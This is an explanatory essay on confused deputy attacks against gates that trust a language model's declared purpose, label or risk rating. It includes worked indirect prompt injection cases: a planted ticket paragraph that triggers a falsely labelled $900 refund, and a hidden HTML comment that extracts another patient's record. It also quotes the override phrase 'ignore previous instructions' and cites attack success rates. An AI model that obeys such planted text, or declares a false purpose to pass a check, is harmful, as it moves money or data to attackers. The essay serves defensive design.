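# Confused deputy attacks on gates that trust a language model's declared intent

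## What is a confused deputy, and why is a language model prone to become one?

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described how a compiler had overwritten a company's billing records. It has come back into use with AI agents, in which a language model reads text from many sources and requests actions such as payments or database queries. In some systems, ordinary code between the request and the action allows the action based on the purpose the model states for it. Anyone who can plant text in the model's input may then be able to supply both the action and its stated purpose.

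### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's "nearly true story" took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, about eleven years before he published it. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write to any file in its home directory.

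The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned the file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every permission check had passed. Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some people might be entitled to write there. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, someone would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. The output code was correct until the staff added the license.

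His diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and the license, and it could not tell the operating system which one a given write relied on. Writing statistics required the license, but writing debugging output should have used only the user's rights, under which the request for (SYSX)BILL would have failed. The engineers added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. But some applications needed more than two, and the system also had kinds of authority unrelated to files.

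A program that switches between authorities declares which one it means to use. In the compiler, that declaration would have been reliable because a programmer had fixed the purpose of each line of code in advance, and nothing a user typed could change it. A language model's declared purpose is less reliable because no programmer fixed it in advance, and the model's input can change it.

### What the operating system checked

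Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines an access control list as a list of the principals that may access an object, where a principal is any entity to which the system grants permissions. A list for (SYSX)BILL would name the principals that may write to it, and the license in effect put the compiler on that list. The system was therefore correct to let the compiler write to the file.

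The compiler supplied a file name without having to indicate which permission it was relying on, and the operating system searched for one that would make the request succeed. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call authority ambient when a program exercises it but does not select it. They compare it to a door without a key that opens for anyone deemed worthy.

A capability removes that search. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Under Hardy's proposal, the compiler would hold one capability for (SYSX)STAT, and the user would give it another for the output file instead of just the file's name. A user with no right to (SYSX)BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

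Least authority, the rule that each component should have only the power its present task needs, would also have helped, but only partly. The compiler needed access to one file and got access to a whole directory, so a narrower grant would have saved the billing records. But the user could still have ruined the statistics by naming (SYSX)STAT as the output file. Miller and colleagues tell a simplified version in which the compiler's job includes writing billing data to BILL. The rule can't stop the attack in that version, because the compiler needs the same access that the attack uses.

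Complete mediation requires the system to check every access at the moment of use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) calls for the same in AI agents, with a decision on each action instead of a broad credential issued at the start. The rule is sound, but it does not guarantee that the check concerns the right fact. Tymshare's operating system checked the write that destroyed the billing file and allowed it.

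### From compiler to agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next step. Most steps that matter are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund function with an amount and an account number. A gate is ordinary deterministic code that allows or refuses a tool call before it takes effect. (Surapani and colleagues call this a policy enforcement point.) The agent corresponds to the compiler in Hardy's story, and the gate to the operating system.

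Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of an agent as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

The model *f* produces the action *a*ₜ from the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory *M*. A web page that the agent fetched two steps ago is part of *Tr*, so it is an input to the same function as the user's request. Nothing in the expression specifies that the model should take instructions only from *p*.

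Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts instructions into content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

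Outside text can also contain instructions that the agent ought to follow. If a user asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction "bake at 350°F" comes from a stranger but is harmless. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as indirect prompt injection only if it came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

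### One stream of text

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an article by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's values so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

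He concludes that engineers should treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that they can repair a classical confused deputy but can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging, and he emphasizes deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do. He also cites a rule of thumb, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would have no privileged tools.

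Developers try to mark the boundary by dividing a model's input into labelled sections for the system's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools, and by training the model to give these different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels determine how a model represents text internally. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of the labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages stayed the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled real user messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's, which shows that how the text sounded affected the models' activations more than its label did.

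The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise and hid in the page a command to send a private file to an outside server. They framed the same command in 212 ways, some of which asserted that the following text came from the user. In 1,000 trials, the agent completed the upload 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most. Framings that claimed to speak for the user made up 24% of all framings and all of the top 5% by this measure. So a false statement about where the text came from had much the same effect inside the model as the genuine label.

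A separate test on harmful chat requests makes a causal explanation more plausible. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning that imitated the target model's style. When they reworded the forgeries to remove that style but kept the argument, the share of requests the models complied with fell from 61% to 10%. The classifier results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work.

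Larger models resist better than these numbers might suggest, though none of those tested resists completely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. They succeeded 8,648 times in changing how an agent behaved in the competition's scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is risky for anyone who relies on the model alone. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5% would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success.

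It is still unclear whether the weakness is permanent. David C argues that it follows from how all language models work, whereas Ye and colleagues treat it as a flaw in what models have learned and ask how design and training might produce a real boundary. To design a gate, it is enough to know that the model behind it will sometimes mistake a stranger's text for the user's.

### The strict sense and the wider sense

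Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for two different situations. Siu and colleagues formalise the strict sense. They write *R* for the set of permitted pairs, so (*user*, *target*) ∈ *R* means the user may access the target. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for a user, where (*user*, *target*) ∉ *R* but (*agent*, *target*) ∈ *R*. In their example, an authenticated employee asks to see everyone's salary. The employee has no right to access the HR database, but the agent does for administrative work, and it runs the query without anyone having injected anything. This is almost exactly Hardy's case, and the remedy is easy to state. The gate should check the user's permissions instead of the agent's.

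In the wider sense of the term, a confused deputy is an agent that injected text steers into an action its user has the right to take. *Kairos* (2026) applies the term to an agent that serves an attacker while staying within the authority its sandbox grants. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it concisely: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the classical problem, uncertainty about which principal the deputy serves, from the new one, uncertainty about what the principal intended. Siu and colleagues also separate the two problems, and classify most of what others call a confused deputy as indirect prompt injection.

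The stretched usage is defensible because it fits the general definition. The agent uses its own authority for whoever planted the text, and that person has no right to the action. But the stretched usage also covers attacks that Hardy's repair does not stop. Suppose a merchant is allowed to change the account that receives the shop's payouts, and asks an agent to do so. Planted text replaces the new account number with the attacker's. A gate that checks the merchant's permissions will still allow the change. Both situations count as confused deputy attacks below, with "strict" or "wider" added where the difference matters.

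The wider sense is also harder to define precisely, as an example from Siu and colleagues shows. A user asks the cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues call following that instruction a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the user's objective. Yet under their formal condition, an instruction from an unauthenticated source is acceptable whenever the resulting action serves that objective, so the order counts as secure. The condition therefore misses an attack that changes one value within a legitimate task.

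Mellafe Zuvic (2026) studies this kind of attack in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. He distinguishes tool exposure, the choice of which tools an agent can see, from a check on the actual values in each call. A format check can reject a malformed account number, but it cannot detect that a well-formed one belongs to an attacker. If the software checks only exposure and format, he writes, the model "effectively supplies both the action and the authorization fact".

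## How does a gate come to depend on what the model says it is doing?

A gate depends on the model's statements when it allows a call based on something the model wrote and has no other source for that information. This can happen in four ways. Suppose a clinic runs an agent that answers patients' messages, books appointments and looks up test results.

In one design, the model picks an intent label from a fixed list and the gate maps the label to an action:

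```
{"intent": "send_results", "channel": "email"}
```

The clinic's table might map `send_results` to a function that emails the latest lab report, and `opening_hours` to one that returns a line of text. The model can request only the entries in the table, but it still chooses among them, and the gate has nothing to compare that choice with.

Other gates let the model name the action itself but require a purpose or a reason with it:

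```
{"tool": "read_record", "patient_id": 4417, "purpose": "treatment"}
```

If the clinic allows the agent to read records for treatment but not for marketing, the last field decides the outcome.

A gate may also ask the model to rate the risk of its own action, or to state whether a person should approve it:

```
{"tool": "run_command", "command": "export_schedule", "risk": "low"}
```

Calls that the model rates low run at once, and the rest wait for a person.

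The remaining form is the hardest to spot, because the model makes no statement about itself:

```
{"tool": "get_lab_results", "patient_id": 4417}
```

The login identifies the patient who is asking. If the gate ignores the login and takes the patient number from the model's call, the model's output determines whose results that patient sees. A reviewer can search the code for fields named intent, purpose or risk, but may miss a patient number because it looks like ordinary data.

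### Why designers ask for a purpose

A stated purpose seems to supply information that fixed permissions lack. The AEGIS Initiative, a small group that publishes draft specifications for governing AI agents, gives the example of an agent that queries network logs to investigate alarms for a company's security team. Injected text might lead the same agent to query the same logs for an attacker. AEGIS (2026) argues that a gate that checks only the caller and the requested operation cannot distinguish these two queries. It has to allow both or refuse both, and refusing both would stop the agent from doing its job.

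A similar problem can arise without an attacker. Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, describes an incident in which an unnamed large retailer's agent had permission to read transaction records and write to a staging ledger. The agent combined the two permissions in a way nobody had foreseen, and the result drew regulatory scrutiny, although nobody had stolen a credential or broken into anything. Banerjee, a consultant on identity systems, concludes that a gate should check what task the agent has declared, whether its actions so far fit that task, and whether the permission it requests is broader than the task needs. He would give the agent a certificate that names the task and expires within minutes. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also calls for controls that take an agent's intent into account.

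Proposals of this kind go by the name of intent-based access control, and there is a good case for them. Many familiar rules turn on purpose. A nurse may open a patient's record to treat the patient but not out of curiosity, and the two acts look the same to the records system. An agent that has gone wrong by accident may also describe its action accurately, so a mismatch between the description and the assigned task can reveal the error. (A different approach takes the limit from the user's own request instead of from the model's account of it.)

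Banerjee's story, though, is better evidence for narrow, short-lived permissions than for declarations. The retailer's agent could have truthfully declared that it was reconciling accounts. A credential that covered only one step of the work would have limited the damage whether or not anyone asked the agent for its purpose.

The certificate's value depends on who filled it in. If a scheduler outside the model assigned the task, the certificate gives the gate information that the model could not have written. If the model named its own task, the signature proves only that nobody has altered the model's statement since it was signed.

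### Stated purposes in databases

Database researchers faced the same difficulty two decades ago, with people instead of models. Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems*, began by observing that privacy policies specify what a company may use data for, whereas ordinary access control specifies who may use it. A company might promise customers that it will use their details for billing and customer service, without saying which employees will see them.

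Their system attaches a set of intended purposes to each piece of data and compares it with the access purpose of each query. The purposes form a tree, in which marketing, for example, covers both direct marketing and marketing by third parties. If *A* is the set of purposes a policy allows and *B* the set it prohibits, the database permits a query with access purpose *p* only if

*p* ∈ *A*↓ − *B*↕

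Here *A*↓ means the purposes in *A* and everything below them in the tree, and *B*↕ means the purposes in *B* and everything above or below them. If a customer accepts every use except third-party marketing, a query for administration succeeds, but a query for marketing in general fails because marketing is above the prohibited purpose in the tree.

The rule is exact, but it depends on *p*, and Byun and Li consider three ways to supply it. Users could state their purpose with each query, which is simple but "requires complete trust on the users". Administrators could register a purpose for each application, which suits a program that does one job but not one that does several. Or the system could infer the purpose from context. If an employee in the shipping department looks up a customer's address during business hours, the purpose is probably shipping. Such inferences are hard to make both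 accurately and efficiently.

They chose to have users state their purpose and added a check. A user writes `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`, and the database verifies that the user's role permits that purpose. Administrators can attach conditions to the role. In one of their examples, members of the email marketing team may claim the purpose "Service-Update" only if their personnel attributes show that they are assigned to that work, and only between 9 am and 5 pm.

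This check establishes that the user may claim the purpose, but not that the claim is true, so an employee with two permitted purposes can name whichever one gives access to the data. That may be tolerable in an office, where each employee has few purposes and can be held to account for misusing them.

Agents make the check weaker. Banerjee reports companies that used a single agent identity for eight different workflows, and a role check on such an identity would accept a purpose from any of them. A stranger's text can also change the word an agent puts after `FOR`, whereas an employee chooses that word. Registering a purpose for each application avoids this weakness because the purpose is fixed in advance, as in Hardy's compiler. But companies most want to use agents that do several jobs, and one fixed purpose would not cover them all.

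### An intent claim for every action

AEGIS presents its own scheme as a successor to purpose-based access control. The specification, AIAM-1, is at version 0.1 and carries the date April 2026. The initiative has submitted the idea to the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, but AIAM-1 remains a draft, not an adopted standard. Its central rule makes each decision a function of three inputs:

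decision = *f*(identity, action, intent context)

The intent context is a structured record, or intent claim, that the agent must produce at the moment it proposes an action. Eight fields are mandatory. Four of them are bookkeeping: an identifier for the claim, a reference to the action it accompanies, and the times at which the agent produced each. The other four concern the substance:

- the registered goal that the action serves
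- a summary of the reasoning, including what prompted the action and why the agent chose it
- the outcome the agent expects
- any earlier actions that this one builds on

The draft also recommends a confidence score between 0 and 1. In condensed form, its sample claim from the security team's agent looks like this:

```
goal:              gc-soc-triage-2026Q2
trigger:           unusual volume of DNS queries from host 10.0.5.42
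rationale:         log query gives the broadest context
expected outcome:  retrieve 24 hours of flow records; no data modification
confidence:        0.87
```

The gate compares the claim with a goal registered as part of the agent's identity, which also includes the model, the software framework and the party accountable for the agent. The goal has a scope, such as telemetry queries, and constraints, such as read-only access. If the claim refers to no active goal, the gate must refuse the action. If the expected outcome falls outside the scope, the gate should send the action to a person. The action itself must satisfy every constraint.

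The gate requires a valid claim, but it also checks whether the agent holds a grant for the operation and its target, and then whether a written policy permits this combination of identity, action and intent. It refuses anything that no policy covers, and if the checks disagree, it applies the most restrictive result. No language model takes part in the evaluation, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. An agent therefore cannot gain access to an operation for which it has no grant by declaring an intent, which makes AIAM-1 considerably safer than a gate that simply accepts a purpose field.

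Within the agent's grants, however, the policies match patterns against the model's own words. One sample policy allows a log query if the expected outcome, a field the model writes, contains the phrase "no data modification" and does not contain the word "external". AEGIS acknowledges that an attacker who understands the patterns could craft claims to match them.

The draft's main worked example does not show that the claim adds much. It compares two log queries with the same operation and target, and describes them as differing only in intent. The legitimate query covers one host's records over 24 hours. The injected query covers every host's records over a year and would send them to the attacker's email address, and its claim openly declares an export for external analysis. The gate refuses the injected query, but the two calls also have very different arguments, and a rule against sending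 logs to outside addresses would refuse the injected one without reading the claim. Intent would make the difference only if both calls had the same arguments, and the gate would then have only the model's text to tell them apart.

AEGIS is frank about false claims. It describes a manipulated agent that steals data and labels the action a routine telemetry query, and it calls the detection of such spoofing an open research problem. The draft recommends that a gate use at least one of four measures:

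- Compare the claim with the agent's history. A configuration change stands out after 500 telemetry queries.
- Check the action's parameters against the claim. A "read-only" query that writes data fails.
- Compare the actual result with the expected outcome afterwards.
- Track whether the agent's high-confidence claims turn out as predicted.

The parameter check is the most useful of these for stopping an attack, because it examines the action itself before it takes effect. A comparison with history can also run in time, but it would miss theft that resembles routine work. Checking the outcome comes too late to protect data that has already left the company, although it may expose a compromised agent before its next action.

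The initiative describes the scheme as "detective and cost-raising", not as prevention. An attacker has to obtain a claim that fits the goal, the parameters and the agent's past behaviour, and each attempt leaves a record. The argument about records is convincing, because the agent cannot alter a claim after submitting it and investigators can later compare the claim with the action. It is harder to assess how much effort the scheme adds for an attacker. AEGIS does not measure this, and the attacker has help writing the claim, because the model already has the goal and the format and fills in the fields itself.

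### Risk and approval flags in coding agents

Coding agents run commands on a developer's computer, and approving each one is tiresome. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users respond to the approval prompts in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some switch to a mode with no restrictions, and others approve commands without understanding them. Some write rules that are far too broad, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that begins with `python`. If the model marks the commands that deserve attention, the user sees fewer prompts, and marking them takes almost no extra computation.

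OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, relies on the model's own risk rating when a developer turns on its model-based risk analyzer. The software adds a required field, `security_risk`, to every tool that can do more than read, and the model fills in the field as it writes the call. The software reads this value and does no separate analysis. By default, it asks the user to confirm the action if the rating is high or unknown, and runs the action without asking if the rating is low or medium.

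OpenHands' developer guide, *Security & Action Confirmation*, warns that this analyzer relies on the model's own risk rating and that attackers can manipulate the model. (Elsewhere the guide describes the analyzer as a separate model, which conflicts with the architecture documentation.) One of the guide's sample scripts tries to trigger a confirmation prompt by asking the agent to print "hello world" and mark the action as high risk. The script can work only if text in the model's input can change the rating.

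OpenHands also provides analyzers that apply fixed rules, for example against recursive deletion, without using a model. A developer can combine these with the model's rating, and the highest rating then applies. The model can then raise a rule's rating but not lower it, so a false "low" can do harm only when the rules miss a dangerous command.

Cline, another coding agent, lets the model decide which commands are safe instead of using a fixed list. According to Cline's *Auto Approve*, the model sets a flag called `requires_approval` on each command, based on the command and its arguments. If the user has switched on "Execute safe commands", commands the model considers safe run without a prompt. Cline recommends leaving this setting off until the user has a specific reason to enable it. Developers who build their own programs on Cline can make the decision in their own code instead. In one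 sample, the surrounding code approves tools that read and requires a person's approval for tools that write.

Codex has similar fields, but they work differently. The default shell tool in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* lets the model request to run a command outside the sandbox by setting a flag, `with_escalated_permissions`, and adding a one-sentence justification. The operating system enforces the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, commands can write only to the current workspace and have no network access. A command runs within those limits unless the model sets the flag, in which case the user has to approve the request under the usual settings. A model that wrongly treats a command as harmless therefore gets no extra access in Codex, whereas in OpenHands or Cline the same error can remove the only approval prompt.

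Users can also hand these approvals to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees the exact request, the user's messages, and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the first model's hidden reasoning. The first model's visible text can still influence the decision. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in testing where the reviewer could be misled into approving a command, and caution that a model hiding its intent might produce a request that looks benign.

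The reviewer examines only a small share of actions, however. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, where nobody had to judge the model's reasons. The reviewer examined the other 720 and approved 713.

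## How does injected text turn a declaration into authority?

Suppose an online shop gives its support staff an assistant that can read customers' tickets, draft replies and issue refunds. Every refund must come with a reason, and the gate sets a limit for each one:

```
duplicate charge:   up to $1,000
goodwill:           up to $50
any other reason:   refuse
```

The limits make sense if the reasons are true. A shop that has charged someone twice owes the money back, whereas a goodwill payment is a gift that staff might hand out too freely.

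### Ticket 4812

An employee asks the assistant to summarise ticket 4812. Most of the ticket is a complaint about a late parcel. Below the complaint, the attacker who filed the ticket has added a paragraph addressed to the assistant, claiming that the billing team has confirmed a double payment and that the assistant must refund $900 before it does anything else. The attack then runs as follows:

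1. The model requests the ticket. The gate allows this because the employee may read tickets.
2. The surrounding software adds the ticket's text, including the planted paragraph, to the model's input.
3. The model proposes a refund to the account named in the paragraph:

```
{"tool": "issue_refund", "amount": 900,
 "account": "ACCT-7730", "reason": "duplicate charge"}
```

4. The gate recognises the tool, finds the reason in its table and confirms that 900 is below 1,000. It allows the call.
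5. The payment service sends the attacker $900. The model then writes its summary, and the employee reads an accurate account of a late parcel.

The gate's code ran correctly, and a test of this call would return the result that the table specifies. The shop meant to allow large refunds when it had charged someone twice, but the code checks whether the model wrote "duplicate charge". The two conditions match only when the model describes the situation accurately.

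Checking the employee's permissions would not have helped, because support staff are allowed to issue refunds. This is a confused deputy attack in the wider sense. The attacker did not need to know the table, because the model needs the list of reasons the refund tool accepts in order to fill in the field, and a story about a double payment would probably have led it to the right label.

### Which calls can the attacker reach?

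Let *T* be the trusted input, such as the developer's instructions and the employee's request, and *U* the untrusted text, here the ticket. The model *f* produces a call *a* and a declaration *d* from both:

(*a*, *d*) = *f*(*T*, *U*)

The gate *G*(*d*, *a*) then allows or refuses the call. Suppose the attacker can steer both outputs completely, so that for any call and any declaration there is some text *U* that makes the model write that pair. The attacker can then reach every call in the set

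*R*₁ = { *a* : *G*(*d*, *a*) = allow for some *d* }

Under the condition "for some *d*", a call is within reach if any declaration would unlock it, because the attacker can supply that declaration. In the shop, *R*₁ contains every refund up to $1,000, to any account. The $50 limit on goodwill refunds doesn't constrain the attacker, who would choose a different label for a larger sum. Against this attacker, the gate is equivalent to one that requires no reason and applies the most generous row of the table to everyone.

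The gate compares the amount in the call with the $1,000 ceiling, so it refuses a $5,000 refund whatever the label. This checks the action itself and would work just as well without the reason field. The field may even have made the shop less safe, because the managers relied on the label when they allowed automatic refunds of up to $1,000. Without it, they might have capped all automatic refunds at $50 and sent larger ones to a person.

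Now suppose the gate reads a context *c* that does not depend on *U*. The attacker can reach only

*R*₂(*c*) = { *a* : *G*(*c*, *a*) = allow }

In the shop, *c* could be the billing record of the customer who filed the ticket. If the record shows a single charge, the gate refuses the refund, however the attacker words the paragraph. A loose rule can still leave many harmful calls in *R*₂, but the attacker can't enlarge *R*₂ by writing text.

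Mellafe Zuvic makes a similar argument about payout accounts. Planted text can change the account number in a proposed call but not the operator's list of verified accounts. He calls a design circular if the model writes its own limits, because the injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the limits.

### What the argument assumes

The result for *R*₂ depends on *c* being independent of the attacker, and a designer can break this condition without noticing. If the gate looks up the billing record by an order number that the model supplies, the attacker can name an order that really does have two charges, and the gate will then read a genuine record that the attacker chose. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of a policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, even when someone drafts the policy offline or software refreshes it during a session.

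A user's click can be forged, even when it looks like independent context. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes Manifold Security's research on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for a click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks, but it does not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension can forge the click with six lines of code.

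The argument also assumes that every action with consequences passes through the gate, and that the gate has no evidence about whether *d* is true. If the gate has such evidence and the attacker cannot write it, that evidence is a context *c* and provides the protection.

A limit outside the model's influence applies to a harmful call regardless of why the model proposes it. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a model trained with a hidden backdoor that responds to a trigger phrase produces the same kind of tool call as a model that has read a malicious email.

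### Attackers with partial control

Few attackers have complete control over a model. Injected text makes an unwanted call more likely, but the model may describe that call in words the attacker would not have chosen. Let *q* be the probability that the text leads the model to propose the call, and *r* the probability that the model then attaches a declaration the gate accepts. The call takes effect with probability *qr*. A gate with the same ceiling that required no reason would let the call through with probability *q*, so requiring a declaration reduces the risk whenever *r* is below 1. For example, the shop's gate would refuse the refund if the model gave its reason as "the ticket asks for this".

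There is reason to expect *r* to be high, though, because the model writes the call and the declaration together, from the same text. A paragraph that convinces the model that the shop owes a customer $900 for a double payment also gives it the reason to put in the declaration. The declaration would add much protection only if the model could accept the action without believing the story behind it.

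The most effective injections tend to present the dangerous action as necessary for the user's task. Mellafe Zuvic compared these "task-aligned" injections with crude ones that request the same action. Task alignment raised the share of trials in which the model attempted the unauthorised action from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large and from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B. But the share fell from 24% to 4% for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, when it was tested in Spanish. The attacks all came from one author's collection, and the scenarios lasted a single turn. The trials also counted attempted actions rather than declarations, so they bear on *q* but do not measure *r*.

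Some attackers control only one of the two outputs, the label or the call. Suppose an employee asks for a $200 goodwill refund, which is over the limit, and planted text changes only the label, to "duplicate charge". The refund goes through, but the attacker did not propose it. Or suppose the employee selects the reason from a menu before the assistant opens the ticket. The reason is then part of *c*, so the attacker can influence only the call. No refund is possible if the employee selected "summarise", but if they selected "duplicate charge", the attacker can still change the account and the amount, up to $1,000.

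### Honest labels, false labels and false arguments

An injected call can pass the gate even when the model declares it honestly. Suppose the planted paragraph in ticket 4812 had asked for a $40 goodwill payment to make up for the late parcel. The model proposes the payment and labels it "goodwill". The label is accurate, but the employee asked only for a summary. Checking the label's accuracy would not reveal the problem, which is that nobody with the authority to request the payment did so. An honest declaration sometimes helps the gate, as it did with the export in the AEGIS example, but an attacker who knows the policy would ask for something that sounds acceptable when the model describes it truthfully.

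In the original version of ticket 4812, the declaration is false because the shop charged the customer only once. The model may have written it in good faith, mistaking the planted paragraph for a message from the billing team, or it may have followed an instruction in the text to copy the label. Searching the model's reasoning for signs of deception would miss the attack if the model was fooled, since a fooled model shows none. Checking the billing record would expose the error in either case.

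A false argument can do harm even when the action is wanted and the declaration is true. If the shop had charged a customer twice and the employee asked for the refund, planted text could still swap the account number, as in the merchant's payout request. The money would then go to the wrong person even though the label "duplicate charge" was correct.

The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant, FailMed AI, with the same flaw as the clinic's call for lab results. Its tool trusts the patient number that the model supplies. At first, a patient called John Doe, logged in as patient 1, could get another patient's record just by asking for it.

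Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that restricted the assistant to the logged-in patient's records. John's direct request now failed. So the researchers gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with an instruction hidden in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. The instruction described patient 2's full history as necessary for the study, and the assistant retrieved that history.

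Quarkslab repaired the tool by making it compare the requested patient number with the user's identity in the login session. It also showed a shorter version that accepts no patient number and reads the identity directly from the session. After the repair, the hidden instruction failed even with the original, weaker prompt. In the notation above, the patient's identity had moved from *a* to *c*.

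The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, so it is weak evidence about how easily current models can be manipulated. It is better evidence about the tool, which would have returned the record to any model that called it. It is also an example of a confused deputy in the strict sense, because John had no right to patient 2's record, and checking his own rights fixed the problem completely. The shop has no equally simple fix, because its employee is entitled to refund any customer.

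### How often do models attempt such calls?

Mellafe Zuvic summarises tests of 27 models under task-aligned injection. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models, the kind a company might use for high-volume routine work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. An attack counted as successful if the model issued the unauthorised call or revealed a marker string planted as proof. All trials ran in a sandbox, so these are rates of attempted actions, and a gate could still have refused the calls.

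Individual models' rates vary widely around the means. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt in every trial, GLM-5.2 in about 9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. A few flagships had high rates. The sweep gives no confidence interval for the gap between the two groups. Price is only a rough guide, so a company choosing a model should look at that model's own rate.

A test closer to the refund example had a similar result for the cheaper models. In a replica of a WhatsApp payment assistant, the attacker presented a change of payout account as a routine update from the finance department. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials. None of the payouts took effect, because Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, checked the account against a list the operator had written.

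More recent models resist injection much better. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites figures OpenAI published in October showing that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection but 97.13% when the attack arrived in outside content, as it does in ticket 4812. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an earlier model also resisted direct injection better than injection through outside content.

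Anthropic's results are lower still on known attacks. Gray Swan, a company that organises public contests in attacking AI agents, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, where success means that the model followed the injected instruction in a test environment:

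| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt injection evaluations.

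Cheap models have also improved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in coding and computer-use tests against attackers who adapt their methods. It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The gap that Mellafe Zuvic found between price tiers may therefore be smaller for the latest models, at least Anthropic's.

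Fixed collections of attacks are a poor test of defences against an attacker who can practise, and Anthropic warns that they can give a false sense of security. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 91% of the attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic then turned on its probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The share of successful attempts fell to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

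The reachability argument requires only that some text *U* exists that produces the call the attacker wants, so the count of scenarios is the better test of it. Such a text existed in nearly all of these 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection each time they try. Those obstacles are smaller when the target is a widely used open-source agent with default settings, since the attacker can install a copy and practice on it privately.

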